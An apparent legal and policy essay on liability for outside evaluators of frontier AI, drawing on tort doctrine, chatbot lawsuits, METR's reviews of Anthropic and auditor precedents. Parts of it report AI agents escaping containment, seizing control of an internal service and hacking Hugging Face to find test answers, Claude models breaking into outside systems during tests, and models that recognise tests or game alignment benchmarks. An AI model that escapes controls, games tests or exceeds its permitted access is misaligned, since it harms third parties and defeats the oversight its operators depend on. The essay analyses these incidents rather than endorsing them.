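# Auditor Liability for Frontier AI Failures, and the Role of Regulation and Government-Backed Insurance

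## What it would mean for an auditor to take on liability

Auditor liability is an outside auditor's legal responsibility for losses that result from a faulty audit. The idea is familiar from accounting but still mostly a proposal in artificial intelligence (AI), where auditors would examine frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each statute sets its own threshold for these companies, based on computing power, revenue or spending. An auditor checks a developer's practices or claims against a stated standard and reports a conclusion, whereas an evaluator tests a model or reviews its risks, often without a fixed standard or a pass-or-fail verdict.

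When a frontier model causes serious harm, the cost falls on the developer, the outside auditor or evaluator, an insurer, the state or the victims. Could auditors and evaluators bear part of it, and would that make anyone safer or better compensated? In *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, asked whether auditors should be liable for faulty audits to the public as well as to their clients. It left the question to courts, agencies and legislatures. The Future Society, a policy group, had told NTIA that putting absolute liability on auditors "would erroneously presuppose their capability to audit for novel risks". The group preferred to split liability between developers, auditors and the businesses that deploy the models.

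### Four arrangements that share a name

"The auditor takes on liability" can describe at least four arrangements, and they send the money in different directions.

The simplest form of auditor liability is a direct suit. People harmed by the model can sue the auditor for damages, on top of any claim they have against the developer.

An indemnity is a contractual promise by one party to cover another's losses or legal bills, so an auditor that indemnifies a developer reimburses the developer after the developer loses in court. The victims are not parties to this contract and may never hear of it. A client can also indemnify its auditor, in which case an auditor that appears to accept responsibility for its verdict may have no money at stake.

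Under a third arrangement, the audit protects the developer in court. A safe harbour frees a party from some liability if it meets stated conditions, such as passing an audit. A weaker version, a rebuttable presumption, requires the court to accept that the developer took proper care unless the other side produces enough evidence against it. California's SB 813 proposed protection of this kind in 2025. This is auditor liability only in a loose sense, because the auditor need not take on any liability. Victims bear the losses that the developer no longer pays for, unless another rule shifts them to someone else. The Future Society warned NTIA of "liability-washing", in which companies commission outside audits with the real aim of escaping liability.

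Finally, an insurer can cover losses in return for a premium. An insurer that inspects a developer before selling it a policy does much of an auditor's work, and it loses its own money if the inspection was poor. Insurance also creates moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Insurers try to limit it by charging careless customers more and by leaving part of each loss with the customer.

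### What a victim has to prove

Most American injury law rests on negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The victim has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care (an obligation to take reasonable precautions on her behalf), that the defendant failed to meet that duty, and that the failure caused her injury.

How much care is reasonable? Courts look at what others in the trade do, but trade custom does not settle the matter. Kierans, Rittichier and Sonsayar (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, recount a 1932 case about a tugboat that carried no working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one. The court still found a breach of duty, because a receiver cost little next to the cargo lost for want of it. Learned Hand, the judge who wrote that opinion, later put the idea as an inequality: leaving out a precaution is careless when

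$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ the probability of the harm it would prevent and $L$ the size of that harm. For AI evaluators the tugboat case is uncomfortable. Their trade has few settled customs, and an evaluator that did exactly what its competitors do could still lose.

Duty is a harder matter for an auditor than for a manufacturer. An auditor plainly owes care to the client that hired it. Whether it owes anything to a stranger whom the client's model later injures is much less clear, and NTIA's staff used the phrase "public fiduciaries" for auditors who would. (A fiduciary is someone whom the law binds to put another's interests first.)

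Causation is even harder to prove. A victim suing an evaluator would have to show that a careful evaluation would have found the fault, and that the developer would then have fixed the model or held it back. The usual standard in civil cases is "more likely than not". If careful evaluators would catch a certain fault three times in ten, a victim suing a careless evaluator would normally recover nothing, rather than 30 percent of her loss, because a careful evaluator would probably have missed the fault too.

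Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of carelessness. American courts apply it to sellers of defective products, and people suing AI developers rely on it. It would probably be of little help against an auditor, who sells an opinion rather than a product, so plaintiffs would usually sue for negligence.

Often several defendants share the blame. Under joint and several liability, each of them owes the victim the full damages, and the victim can collect from whichever has money. A defendant that has paid more than its share can demand contribution from the others. States have limited this rule. California generally keeps it for economic losses such as medical bills and lost earnings, but not for pain and suffering, where each defendant owes only its own share.

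### How people sue AI developers now

In the United States, people who say an AI system injured them mostly rely on this ordinary state law. California's Civil Code has long made everyone responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill". *California AB 316* (2025) bars a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, and the law firm Baker Botts calls it "narrow but targeted".

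The bill is narrow. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill, concedes that no defendant had yet won by arguing that the AI did it. The analysis cites one attempt. After Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, the airline told a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay 812.02 dollars. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, pointed out that the bill does not lighten a plaintiff's burden of proof.

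Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that courts might read the bill as excluding all evidence about the AI system, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of other parties. The enacted text has a clause, absent from the version the committee analysed, that preserves a defendant's right to present such evidence, including evidence on the comparative fault "of any other person or entity". Those words are wide enough to cover an auditor that examined the model and missed the problem, so a Californian developer can try to blame the auditor even though it can no longer blame the AI system itself.

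The main test of developers' liability so far is a group of suits over ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. In the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (3 February 2026), Judge Stephen Murphy joined twelve of them into one proceeding and paused them until a trial judge took over. The plaintiffs who asked for coordination describe ChatGPT as an unreasonably dangerous product that OpenAI released without reasonable safety testing or adequate warnings. The alleged design defects include a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms and a tendency to agree with the user. Their lawyers admitted that appeal courts have said very little about this sort of harm.

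*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal post, describes the suits as familiar doctrines applied to a novel situation. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, for instance, the plaintiffs plead strict liability, alleging that ChatGPT was defective because it did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents many of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old, and expected them to join the San Francisco proceeding. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) reported that on 1 December the families were still waiting to learn whether the law can hold the company responsible. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported that Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April to dismiss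 or pause a separate federal case, over a man who killed his mother and then himself, because the state proceedings would not resolve all of its claims.

The defendants who filed a brief on coordination were OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman, and the court's order mentions no auditor or evaluator. An earlier case against another chatbot company, Character.AI, suggests how an evaluator might become a defendant. Judge Anne Conway let claims proceed against Google as well. According to Tech Justice Law, which acted for the plaintiff, it was enough at that stage to allege that Google had significantly assisted Character.AI's operations and actually knew of the product's dangers. An evaluator that found a serious fault and still publicly endorsed the launch might face a similar claim. If the evaluator missed the fault, it would lack that knowledge, and a plaintiff would have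 to prove negligence instead.

State governments have taken a different approach. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general sued on 14 October. The main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. Iowa added a count over the company's testing of autonomous agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). Charges about safety claims are closer to an auditor's business than charges about product design, because a favourable audit is a safety claim that the client can repeat to its customers.

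Other plaintiffs want a court order, not money. In the *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other groups ask a San Francisco court for an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The groups cite a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of AI agents escaped a supposedly protected environment at OpenAI and hacked into another company's platform. According to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), they aim to "halt further development". Such an order could prevent future losses but would not compensate anyone for past ones.

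Audits may affect liability cases even when the auditor pays no damages. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told NTIA that people harmed by AI often lack the information to make even an initial case, and that a published audit can supply some of it. For the same reason, a developer thinking about its own defence may keep its audits private.

### A 2 billion dollar harm and a 30 million dollar evaluator

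Some invented numbers make the size of the problem clearer. Take a model with a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing 2 billion dollars of harm. The expected loss, meaning the average per year over a very long run, is

$$0.001 \times \$2{,}000{,}000{,}000 = \$2{,}000{,}000.$$

An evaluator with 10 million dollars in assets and 20 million in liability insurance has examined the model. If the worst happens and a court holds the evaluator responsible for all of it, the evaluator and its insurer can pay 30 million between them, which is 1.5 percent of the harm. The evaluator's expected loss, with its insurer's share included, is

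$$0.001 \times \$30{,}000{,}000 = \$30{,}000.$$

A party in this position is judgment-proof, meaning it has too little money to pay what a court would award for the harm. Ten million dollars is a substantial sum for a small research organisation, and the firm could pay the damages in most lawsuits, but not those from the kind of disaster it was hired to look for.

The value of the evaluator's liability to victims depends almost entirely on the developer. The table assumes the developer can pay the full 2 billion and has no defence of its own. The row on the developer's insurance assumes a policy of 500 million.

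| Arrangement (millions of dollars) | Developer pays | Evaluator and its insurer pay | Developer's insurer pays | Victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator has no liability | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Victims can also sue the evaluator | 1,970 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Evaluator indemnifies the developer | 1,970 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Audit bars suits against the developer; evaluator liable | 0 | 30 | 0 | 1,970 |
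| Audit bars suits against both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Developer insures itself; evaluator has no liability | 1,500 | 0 | 500 | 0 |

If the developer is solvent, victims gain nothing from being able to sue the evaluator, whose 30 million only reduces what the developer pays. (The indemnity row is generous, because professional liability policies often exclude promises made by contract, which would leave the evaluator with only its own 10 million.) If the developer is a smaller company with 300 million, the evaluator's money reaches the victims and raises their recovery from 15 percent to 16.5 percent. The large numbers in the right-hand column come from protecting the developer, and an evaluator of this size cannot make up for them.

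The effect on care is worse than the effect on compensation. Suppose extra testing would cost the evaluator 200,000 dollars a year and halve the chance of the disaster. It would reduce expected harm by a million dollars a year, so skipping it is careless by Hand's inequality. But testing would reduce the evaluator's expected liability by only 15,000 dollars a year under strict liability, or 30,000 under negligence, where a careful evaluator owes nothing. Skipping the tests is far cheaper for the evaluator under either rule, and its incentive to test would be no stronger if the harm were 20 billion dollars, because it can lose at most 30 million.

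Even 30,000 dollars a year overstates the pressure, because it assumes that the victims always win, when many could lose on causation alone. The insurer also bears two thirds of that sum. Unless the premium rises when the evaluator cuts corners, the evaluator's own stake is 0.1 percent of 10 million, or 10,000 dollars a year. Evaluators do have other reasons to be careful, such as their reputation and the convictions of their staff, and the directors of a small firm may fear bankruptcy more than the average loss suggests. But those motives exist without liability, and liability probably would not add much to them.

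By contrast, a solvent developer that faces the full claim has an expected loss of $2 million a year. The extra testing would cut that loss by $1 million, so the developer would benefit from paying the $200,000 itself. A safe harbour can therefore reduce safety as well as compensation, because it removes the developer's $2 million incentive to take care and leaves the evaluator with an incentive of $30,000 at most.

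Buying enough insurance to cover the whole 2 billion would cost the evaluator at least 2 million a year, before the insurer's expenses and profit. That is a fifth of everything the evaluator owns. It would have to pass the cost on in its fee, so the developer might as well buy the policy directly.

Developers can be judgment-proof too, if the harm is large enough. Kierans and colleagues note that a nuclear accident could cause more damage than the whole industry can pay for, and they see the same danger in AI. They propose certifying developers of risky models and, in exchange, capping what those developers owe at an amount tied to the available insurance. They think companies would otherwise resist certification too strongly for it to pass. The cap doesn't reduce the harm from an accident, as they say of the nuclear version. Any loss above the cap falls on the victims or the state.

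## What today's frontier AI evaluators can vouch for

The organisations that evaluate frontier models range from small non-profits to one of the world's largest consulting companies. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, tests what AI models can do on their own and reviews what developers say about the models' risks. Apollo Research looks for models that deceive their users or developers. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models for the British government. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, named two more evaluators in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026): SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological risks, and Accenture, the consulting company.

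Accenture could pay damages that would bankrupt a small non-profit. A government could also pay them, but might not have to. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that people could not sue the federal government for carelessly certifying an aircraft that later caught fire. An American agency that tested AI models would probably rely on the same protection.

### Money, access and contracts

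METR raises donations, but commercial evaluators normally charge the company they examine, which gives them a reason to please it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and for rules that stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor.

Funding from donations does not guarantee independence. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to withdraw, and because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke.

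Evaluators' access to AI developers has changed quickly. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts of its own report and other material. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents used inside four developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that between August and October 2026, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and time with its researchers. METR neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. In mid-October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access".

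Brundage and colleagues describe the contracts behind this access as bespoke, with terms the public rarely sees, and say developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. METR does publish what a developer could remove from its reports. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development (R&D). Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it, and redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR's redaction statements do not cover damages, so outsiders cannot tell from them whether Anthropic has promised to indemnify METR, or whether the contract caps what METR would owe for a careless review.

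Evaluators already face legal risks unrelated to their verdicts. One risk comes from holding developers' secrets. METR (2026) reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. Evaluators' tests can also harm third parties. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during hacking tests, all built by one outside partner. A misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet, although their instructions said they were in a simulation. A victim who could trace that misconfiguration to the partner would have a much more ordinary negligence claim than someone suing over a mistaken report, because the partner's own test would have caused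 the harm.

### METR's October review

In August 2026 Anthropic published a *Risk Report* (2026) that covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from "very low" previously, as a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR call their work "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, under terms that predated the employee-like access. Anthropic could veto publication of the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing. METR made small changes after Anthropic's comments and kept all its conclusions.

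Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than outsiders would have supposed. They were also not confident that the methods behind the assessment would detect a higher risk if there were one.

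Anthropic itself lists some ways the methods could fail: the models may have hidden abilities, they may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and some misalignment may appear only in situations nobody thought to test. A model that behaves well because it has recognised the test gets the same score as one that always behaves well. Training can add to the problem. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game alignment benchmarks.

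Could a body that reports this much doubt sensibly guarantee the result? Take the invented model from before, with its 0.1 percent yearly chance of a 2 billion dollar harm, and suppose that figure is only the evaluator's best guess. The evaluator thinks there is one chance in ten that its methods have missed something, in which case the real figure is 2 percent. The chance it should use in setting a price is

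$$0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.02 = 0.0029,$$

or 0.29 percent. A promise to pay for the harm would then cost the evaluator an average of 5.8 million dollars a year, against 2 million if it trusted its best guess. More than two thirds of that cost comes from the possibility that the methods failed, which is the part the evaluator knows least about. Guaranteeing many models would not spread the risk much either, because the same blind spot could affect all of them.

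So METR could not sensibly guarantee the result, and it did not offer to. Its conclusion also goes out of date quickly. If the risk is low mainly because the models are limited, the conclusion weakens with each more capable model. The review came out in October and covered the models Anthropic had in July.

### Vouching for a procedure, a fact or an outcome

An evaluator that cannot guarantee safety may still be able to guarantee something narrower.

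An evaluator vouches for a procedure when it states which tests it ran, on which version of the model, and with what access. It controls all of these. One example is the statement that the October review rested only on Anthropic's internal report, which a court could check against METR's records. Making an evaluator pay for a false statement about its own work seems hard to object to.

Vouching for a fact means confirming something about the developer or its systems on a given date. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the R&D section of Anthropic's February report and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". Anyone with the survey data can check this, but other facts are harder to check. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* mentions that one of the company's classifiers (automated filters for dangerous material) had an eleven-month gap that the company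 had failed to notice. An auditor that took Anthropic's word that the filter was working during that time would have vouched for something false.

A true statement can also mislead. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that METR calculated from the private version of the report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. An auditor could have warranted the public statement without ever having to pay, even though "about 2" would have told readers more.

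Victims care about whether the model causes a disaster. Evaluators tend to give an opinion on how likely a disaster is, and a disaster does not prove that opinion wrong, since events with a 0.1 percent chance sometimes happen. An evaluator that promised to pay after any disaster, regardless of the quality of its work, would be selling insurance.

In its May review, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating R&D was very low, but found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR would probably have disagreed based on the report alone, but later evidence, including its own tests of the model, persuaded it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's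 early warning threshold. Both reviews would be hard to turn into a pass-or-fail certificate.

### What an auditor could warrant at each assurance level

Brundage and colleagues, who include staff of METR and Apollo Research, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels, but take less for granted and examine more of the company as the level rises. The levels have no warranties attached, so the right-hand column of the table is an inference about what an auditor could reasonably promise.

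| Level | What the audit involves | What the auditor could warrant |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, and the suggested baseline for all frontier AI. Relies heavily on company information and mainly covers a particular system. | Its own procedure, and its test results for a named version of the model |
| AAL-2 | A near-term goal for the leading developers. More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a wider view of company-level risks. | Also the facts it checked itself, such as whether a safeguard was running on a given date |
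| AAL-3 | Not yet feasible. Fewer assumptions and wider coverage of systems and internal processes. | Also facts about the company as a whole, with stated exceptions |
| AAL-4 | Not yet feasible. The auditor can rule out materially significant deception by the company. | Also that the company did not deceive it about anything important |

Even AAL-4 does not guarantee that a model won't cause harm. A company could honestly show its auditor everything, and both could still miss a dangerous tendency in the model.

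METR's October review, which relied on a single company document, probably belongs near the bottom of this scale. Employee-like access could bring later work closer to AAL-2. Any warranty would also need an expiry date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the systems change.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This is the incident the Irreplaceable Education Fund cites in its complaint. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal research model. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI had intentionally reduced the models' safeguards for the test. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the open internet, but they got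 onto it and searched Hugging Face's systems for the answers to the test.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no evidence of tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public. It also reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to Willison (2026). On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. OpenAI added in a later technical report that the agents had downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the affair "very weird and unprecedented" (CBS News, 2026).

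A court would probably focus mostly on the weeks before the break-in, which OpenAI describes in the same report. In May agents started leaving one another messages through an internal software service, and by 26 May some had used a flaw in it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to the hacking test, but on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run. The service went down on 4 July, and OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI shut the service off, blocked the routes it knew about, and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. The next day agents began to get out through a different flaw. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI detected the suspicious activity on 19 July.

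A victim suing OpenAI would have good evidence of carelessness. Under Hand's inequality, the burden of the precaution was a delay to some internal tests, and the chance of another escape was not negligible, since agents had reached the internet before. Causation also looks possible to prove, because these agents would not have been running on 11 July if OpenAI had kept the tests switched off after 5 July. OpenAI could reply that it had fixed the flaws it knew of and that nobody knew of the new one, but courts generally ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, and the exact route matters less. OpenAI has conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. In California, AB 316 would prevent it from arguing that the agents acted autonomously.

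The type of loss would weaken a suit by Hugging Face. American courts often refuse damages when carelessness causes financial loss but no injury or property damage, so Hugging Face would have to show that a break-in counts as damage to its systems. Anti-hacking statutes allow some private suits, but they generally require intent, and OpenAI calls the agents' actions unintended. OpenAI could also point to flaws in Hugging Face's own software and to users who had left their credentials publicly exposed. Hugging Face may not want to sue anyway, since Delangue thanked OpenAI for its collaboration.

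A claim against an outside evaluator would be far weaker. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, assessed the models' behaviour after the event. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI cites the institute's correct finding that such models can increasingly sustain long, complex hacking operations. Besides, the model mainly responsible was a prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so an evaluator hired to check models before release might never have seen it.

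Suppose, though, that an evaluator had examined both models in June and reported that OpenAI could test them safely. Hugging Face would have to establish all of the following:

- The evaluator's job included OpenAI's containment and monitoring, and not only the models' abilities.
- The evaluator owed a duty of care to Hugging Face, a stranger that had probably never read the report.
- A careful evaluator would have found the weakness.
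- OpenAI would have acted on the warning.

The last of these may be the hardest to prove. OpenAI's own staff saw several warning signs and let the tests continue, so the evaluator could argue that one more warning would have changed nothing. Hugging Face could reply that, by OpenAI's own account, the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped how significant the agents' messages were, so an outside report addressed to them might have succeeded where the alarms did not. A jury could believe that, but it is a guess about what people at OpenAI would have done.

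A fuller audit would make the evaluator easier to sue. At AAL-2, the auditor examines company-level risks, and Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover information security and internal use of models, the areas where OpenAI's failures occurred. An evaluator that measures only a model's hacking skill can argue that containment was outside the scope of its work.

### Would liability improve the evaluations?

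The best argument for liability is that it would give evaluators a reason to refuse weak terms. An evaluator that could lose money on a careless verdict might turn down a "relatively lightweight" review or insist on seeing raw records. It could point out to the developer that its insurer would not allow anything less. Such demands can uncover problems. While assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic noticed that its own search had missed a set of transcripts, and it then found the fourth of its break-ins. Liability might also partly make up for a lack of independence, since an evaluator with friends at the developer would still have to pay for a careless verdict.

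But an evaluator cannot check evidence it has no right to see. As long as Anthropic can decline requests and withdraw access, METR would be liable for risks that Anthropic controls. Negligence law also needs some standard of good practice, and Cotra describes the science of loss-of-control risk as "nascent", with no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control. She worries that talk of auditing and verifying is premature.

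Small evaluators might stop doing evaluations if they could be sued. The cost of legal defence can ruin a small organisation even when it wins. Donors give to METR for research, and few would want their money spent on lawsuits. Even credit-rating agencies, which are much richer, withdrew their ratings from some bond offerings in 2010 when a new American law exposed them to suits. If the non-profits left, the work would pass to companies like Accenture, which can afford insurance but are also the most likely to depend on developers' fees.

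Evaluators that stayed would write more guardedly. A cautious lawyer would cut the sentence in METR's October review agreeing that the risk is low. The criticism of Anthropic's evidence would be fairly safe to keep, since a victim would hardly sue METR for having been too gloomy. Readers would then see a list of defects but not know how worried METR was. Legislators use these judgments too. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave a Senate subcommittee written evidence on AI agent incidents (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). An evaluator afraid of lawsuits might also warn about every model, and developers would soon learn to ignore its warnings.

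Evaluators like METR would probably lose more than they gain by accepting liability for outcomes. They could much more easily accept liability for false statements about procedure, hidden conflicts of interest and knowingly false conclusions, because an honest evaluator can avoid all three. For careless factual errors, it would make sense to hold an evaluator liable only for what it said it had checked. Besides damages, a government that licenses verifiers can penalise them by revoking their licences.

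Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for good-faith safety research and auditing. Such calls respond to two risks, that developers will retaliate and that accident victims will sue. A researcher who provokes a model into misbehaving may break the developer's terms of use, and perhaps computer-misuse law, so the developer could sue or cut off access. Protecting researchers from this does not harm accident victims and probably helps them, because more people can look for faults. Protecting evaluators from victims' lawsuits is harder to justify. Brundage and colleagues would make safe harbours conditional on following established best practices and design them to avoid "a liability gap". Victims lose nothing if only the evaluator is shielded, as long as the developer stays fully liable and can pay.

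## Financial auditors and credit raters: who may sue when the verdict is wrong

Financial auditors, like most AI evaluators, are paid by the company they examine, but third parties rely on their reports. Courts have disagreed since the 1920s about which third parties may sue over a careless audit, and have mostly decided that very few may.

### The theory of gatekeeper liability

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public needs an auditor to sign its accounts, so an auditor can stop a fraudulent sale by refusing to sign. Legal scholars call a private party with this power a gatekeeper. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should hold such a party liable for misconduct that it could prevent but neither commits nor chiefly profits from. He set four demanding conditions. Penalties on the wrongdoer must be too weak to deter the misconduct, and the gatekeeper must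 have too little incentive to intervene without liability. The gatekeeper must also be able to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost and stop it reliably, even if the wrongdoer looks for a more lenient gatekeeper.

METR fails on that last point, because Anthropic can release a model without METR's approval. Kraakman's argument would apply to METR only if a statute required that approval before release.

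Many scholars used to think that reputation made liability unnecessary. The American judge Frank Easterbrook wrote in 1990 that accountants would be irrational to join in a client's fraud, because they have so much reputation to lose. Partnoy replied in *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* (2001) that a rational firm weighs the short-term gain from a false certificate against the long-term damage, and sometimes the gain is larger. He also doubted that credit raters depend on their reputations. Regulations oblige many companies to obtain ratings, which keeps the raters in business even when they rate badly.

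Coffee (2019), in *Why Do Auditors Fail?*, attributes audit failures to who hires the auditors. Auditors serve investors, but managers choose them and may prefer a deferential, perfunctory audit. An auditor selling to such managers does best by keeping its costs down.

*Strict Liability for Gatekeepers* (Partnoy, 2004) compares Coffee's and Partnoy's proposals for strict liability with a limit. Coffee would cap what a gatekeeper owes at a multiple, for instance ten times, of the highest annual revenue it recently earned from the client. Partnoy would make the gatekeeper pay a percentage of whatever the client pays out, which the gatekeeper and client would negotiate above a legal minimum of perhaps 1 to 5 percent. The gatekeeper would have to publish the percentage, so investors could use it to judge the gatekeeper's confidence in the client. Coffee objected that the four big audit firms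 would hardly compete to offer more than the minimum.

In the hypothetical AI disaster described earlier, the harm is $2 billion and the evaluator charges the developer $1 million a year. Coffee's formula would make the evaluator pay $10 million, ten times its annual fee. Partnoy's, at 5 percent of the harm, would make it pay $100 million, more than three times the $30 million that the evaluator and its insurer have between them. Coffee's formula is more realistic for a small firm, but METR would owe nothing under it because it charges developers no fee.

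### Ultramares: a careless audit and an unknown lender

Fred Stern & Co. borrowed money to import rubber. In February 1924 its auditors, Touche, Niven & Co., certified a balance sheet that showed a net worth of about $1.07 million and gave Stern 32 numbered copies. But Stern was insolvent. An employee had added $706,843 of fictitious sales to the ledger by hand. The seventeen invoices supporting the entry had no shipping numbers or customers' order numbers, and the auditors could not recall whether they had looked at them.

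Ultramares, a finance company, insisted on seeing a certified balance sheet before it would lend to Stern. It received one of the copies and made a series of loans. Stern went bankrupt in January 1925, and a jury later ordered the auditors to pay Ultramares $187,576.32 for negligence.

The New York Court of Appeals, in *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931), threw that award out, even though Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo agreed that a jury could find the audit careless. The auditors knew that Stern would show the balance sheet to lenders, but nobody had told them about Ultramares or its loans. If accountants could be sued over a mere blunder, Cardozo wrote, they would face "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He contrasted an earlier case in which public weighers who wrongly certified a load of beans had to repay the buyer, because the whole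 purpose of the weighing was to inform that particular buyer. He thought that extending the same duty to everyone who might read a balance sheet was a job for the legislature.

Ultramares did win a new trial on its separate claim of fraud, which Cardozo defined broadly. The auditors had certified as a fact that the balance sheet agreed with Stern's books. If they did not know whether it agreed, a stranger could sue them for fraud, even if they believed it did. They had also given an opinion that the balance sheet was a true picture of the business, and an opinion is fraudulent if the expert does not genuinely believe it. Strangers could likewise sue an AI evaluator for fraud if it reported a test it had never run. If it ran the test carelessly and honestly misjudged the risk, *Ultramares* would bar them from suing it for negligence.

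### Bily: three reasons to keep strangers out

Osborne Computer Corporation sold the first portable personal computer for the mass market, and by autumn 1982 its sales had reached 10 million dollars a month. Arthur Young, then one of the eight biggest accounting firms, gave an unqualified opinion on Osborne's 1982 accounts, which showed a profit of 69,000 dollars. An expert for the investors later estimated that Osborne had in fact lost more than 3 million dollars, and counted over 40 deficiencies in the audit. One of Arthur Young's senior auditors had found 1.3 million dollars of unrecorded liabilities and recommended telling Osborne's board about weak accounting controls, but the auditor's superiors did not do so.

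Osborne went bankrupt in September 1983. A jury cleared Arthur Young of fraud and of negligent misrepresentation (a false statement made honestly but without reasonable grounds) but found it negligent, and awarded the investors about 4.3 million dollars. In *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co* (1992), the California Supreme Court reversed the verdict by five votes to two. Under its rule, only the client can sue an auditor for general negligence. Outsiders can sue for negligent misrepresentation if the auditor meant its report to influence them in a particular kind of transaction. Foreseeable readers can sue for fraud.

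The majority's main concern was that an auditor's liability could be out of proportion to its fault. The client writes the accounts, controls the evidence and decides who sees the report, yet after a bankruptcy the auditor may be the only defendant with money. The majority also doubted that the audit had caused the investors' losses, because the investors had been chasing a fashionable company and IBM's personal computer did Osborne considerable damage in 1983.

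The majority also reasoned that investors can protect themselves by commissioning their own audit, demanding security for a loan or spreading their money over many companies.

Finally, the majority did not believe that more lawsuits would produce better audits. It quoted the legal economist Daniel Fischel, whose point fits into a short formula. If $L$ is what a lawsuit costs the auditor, the reward for being careful is

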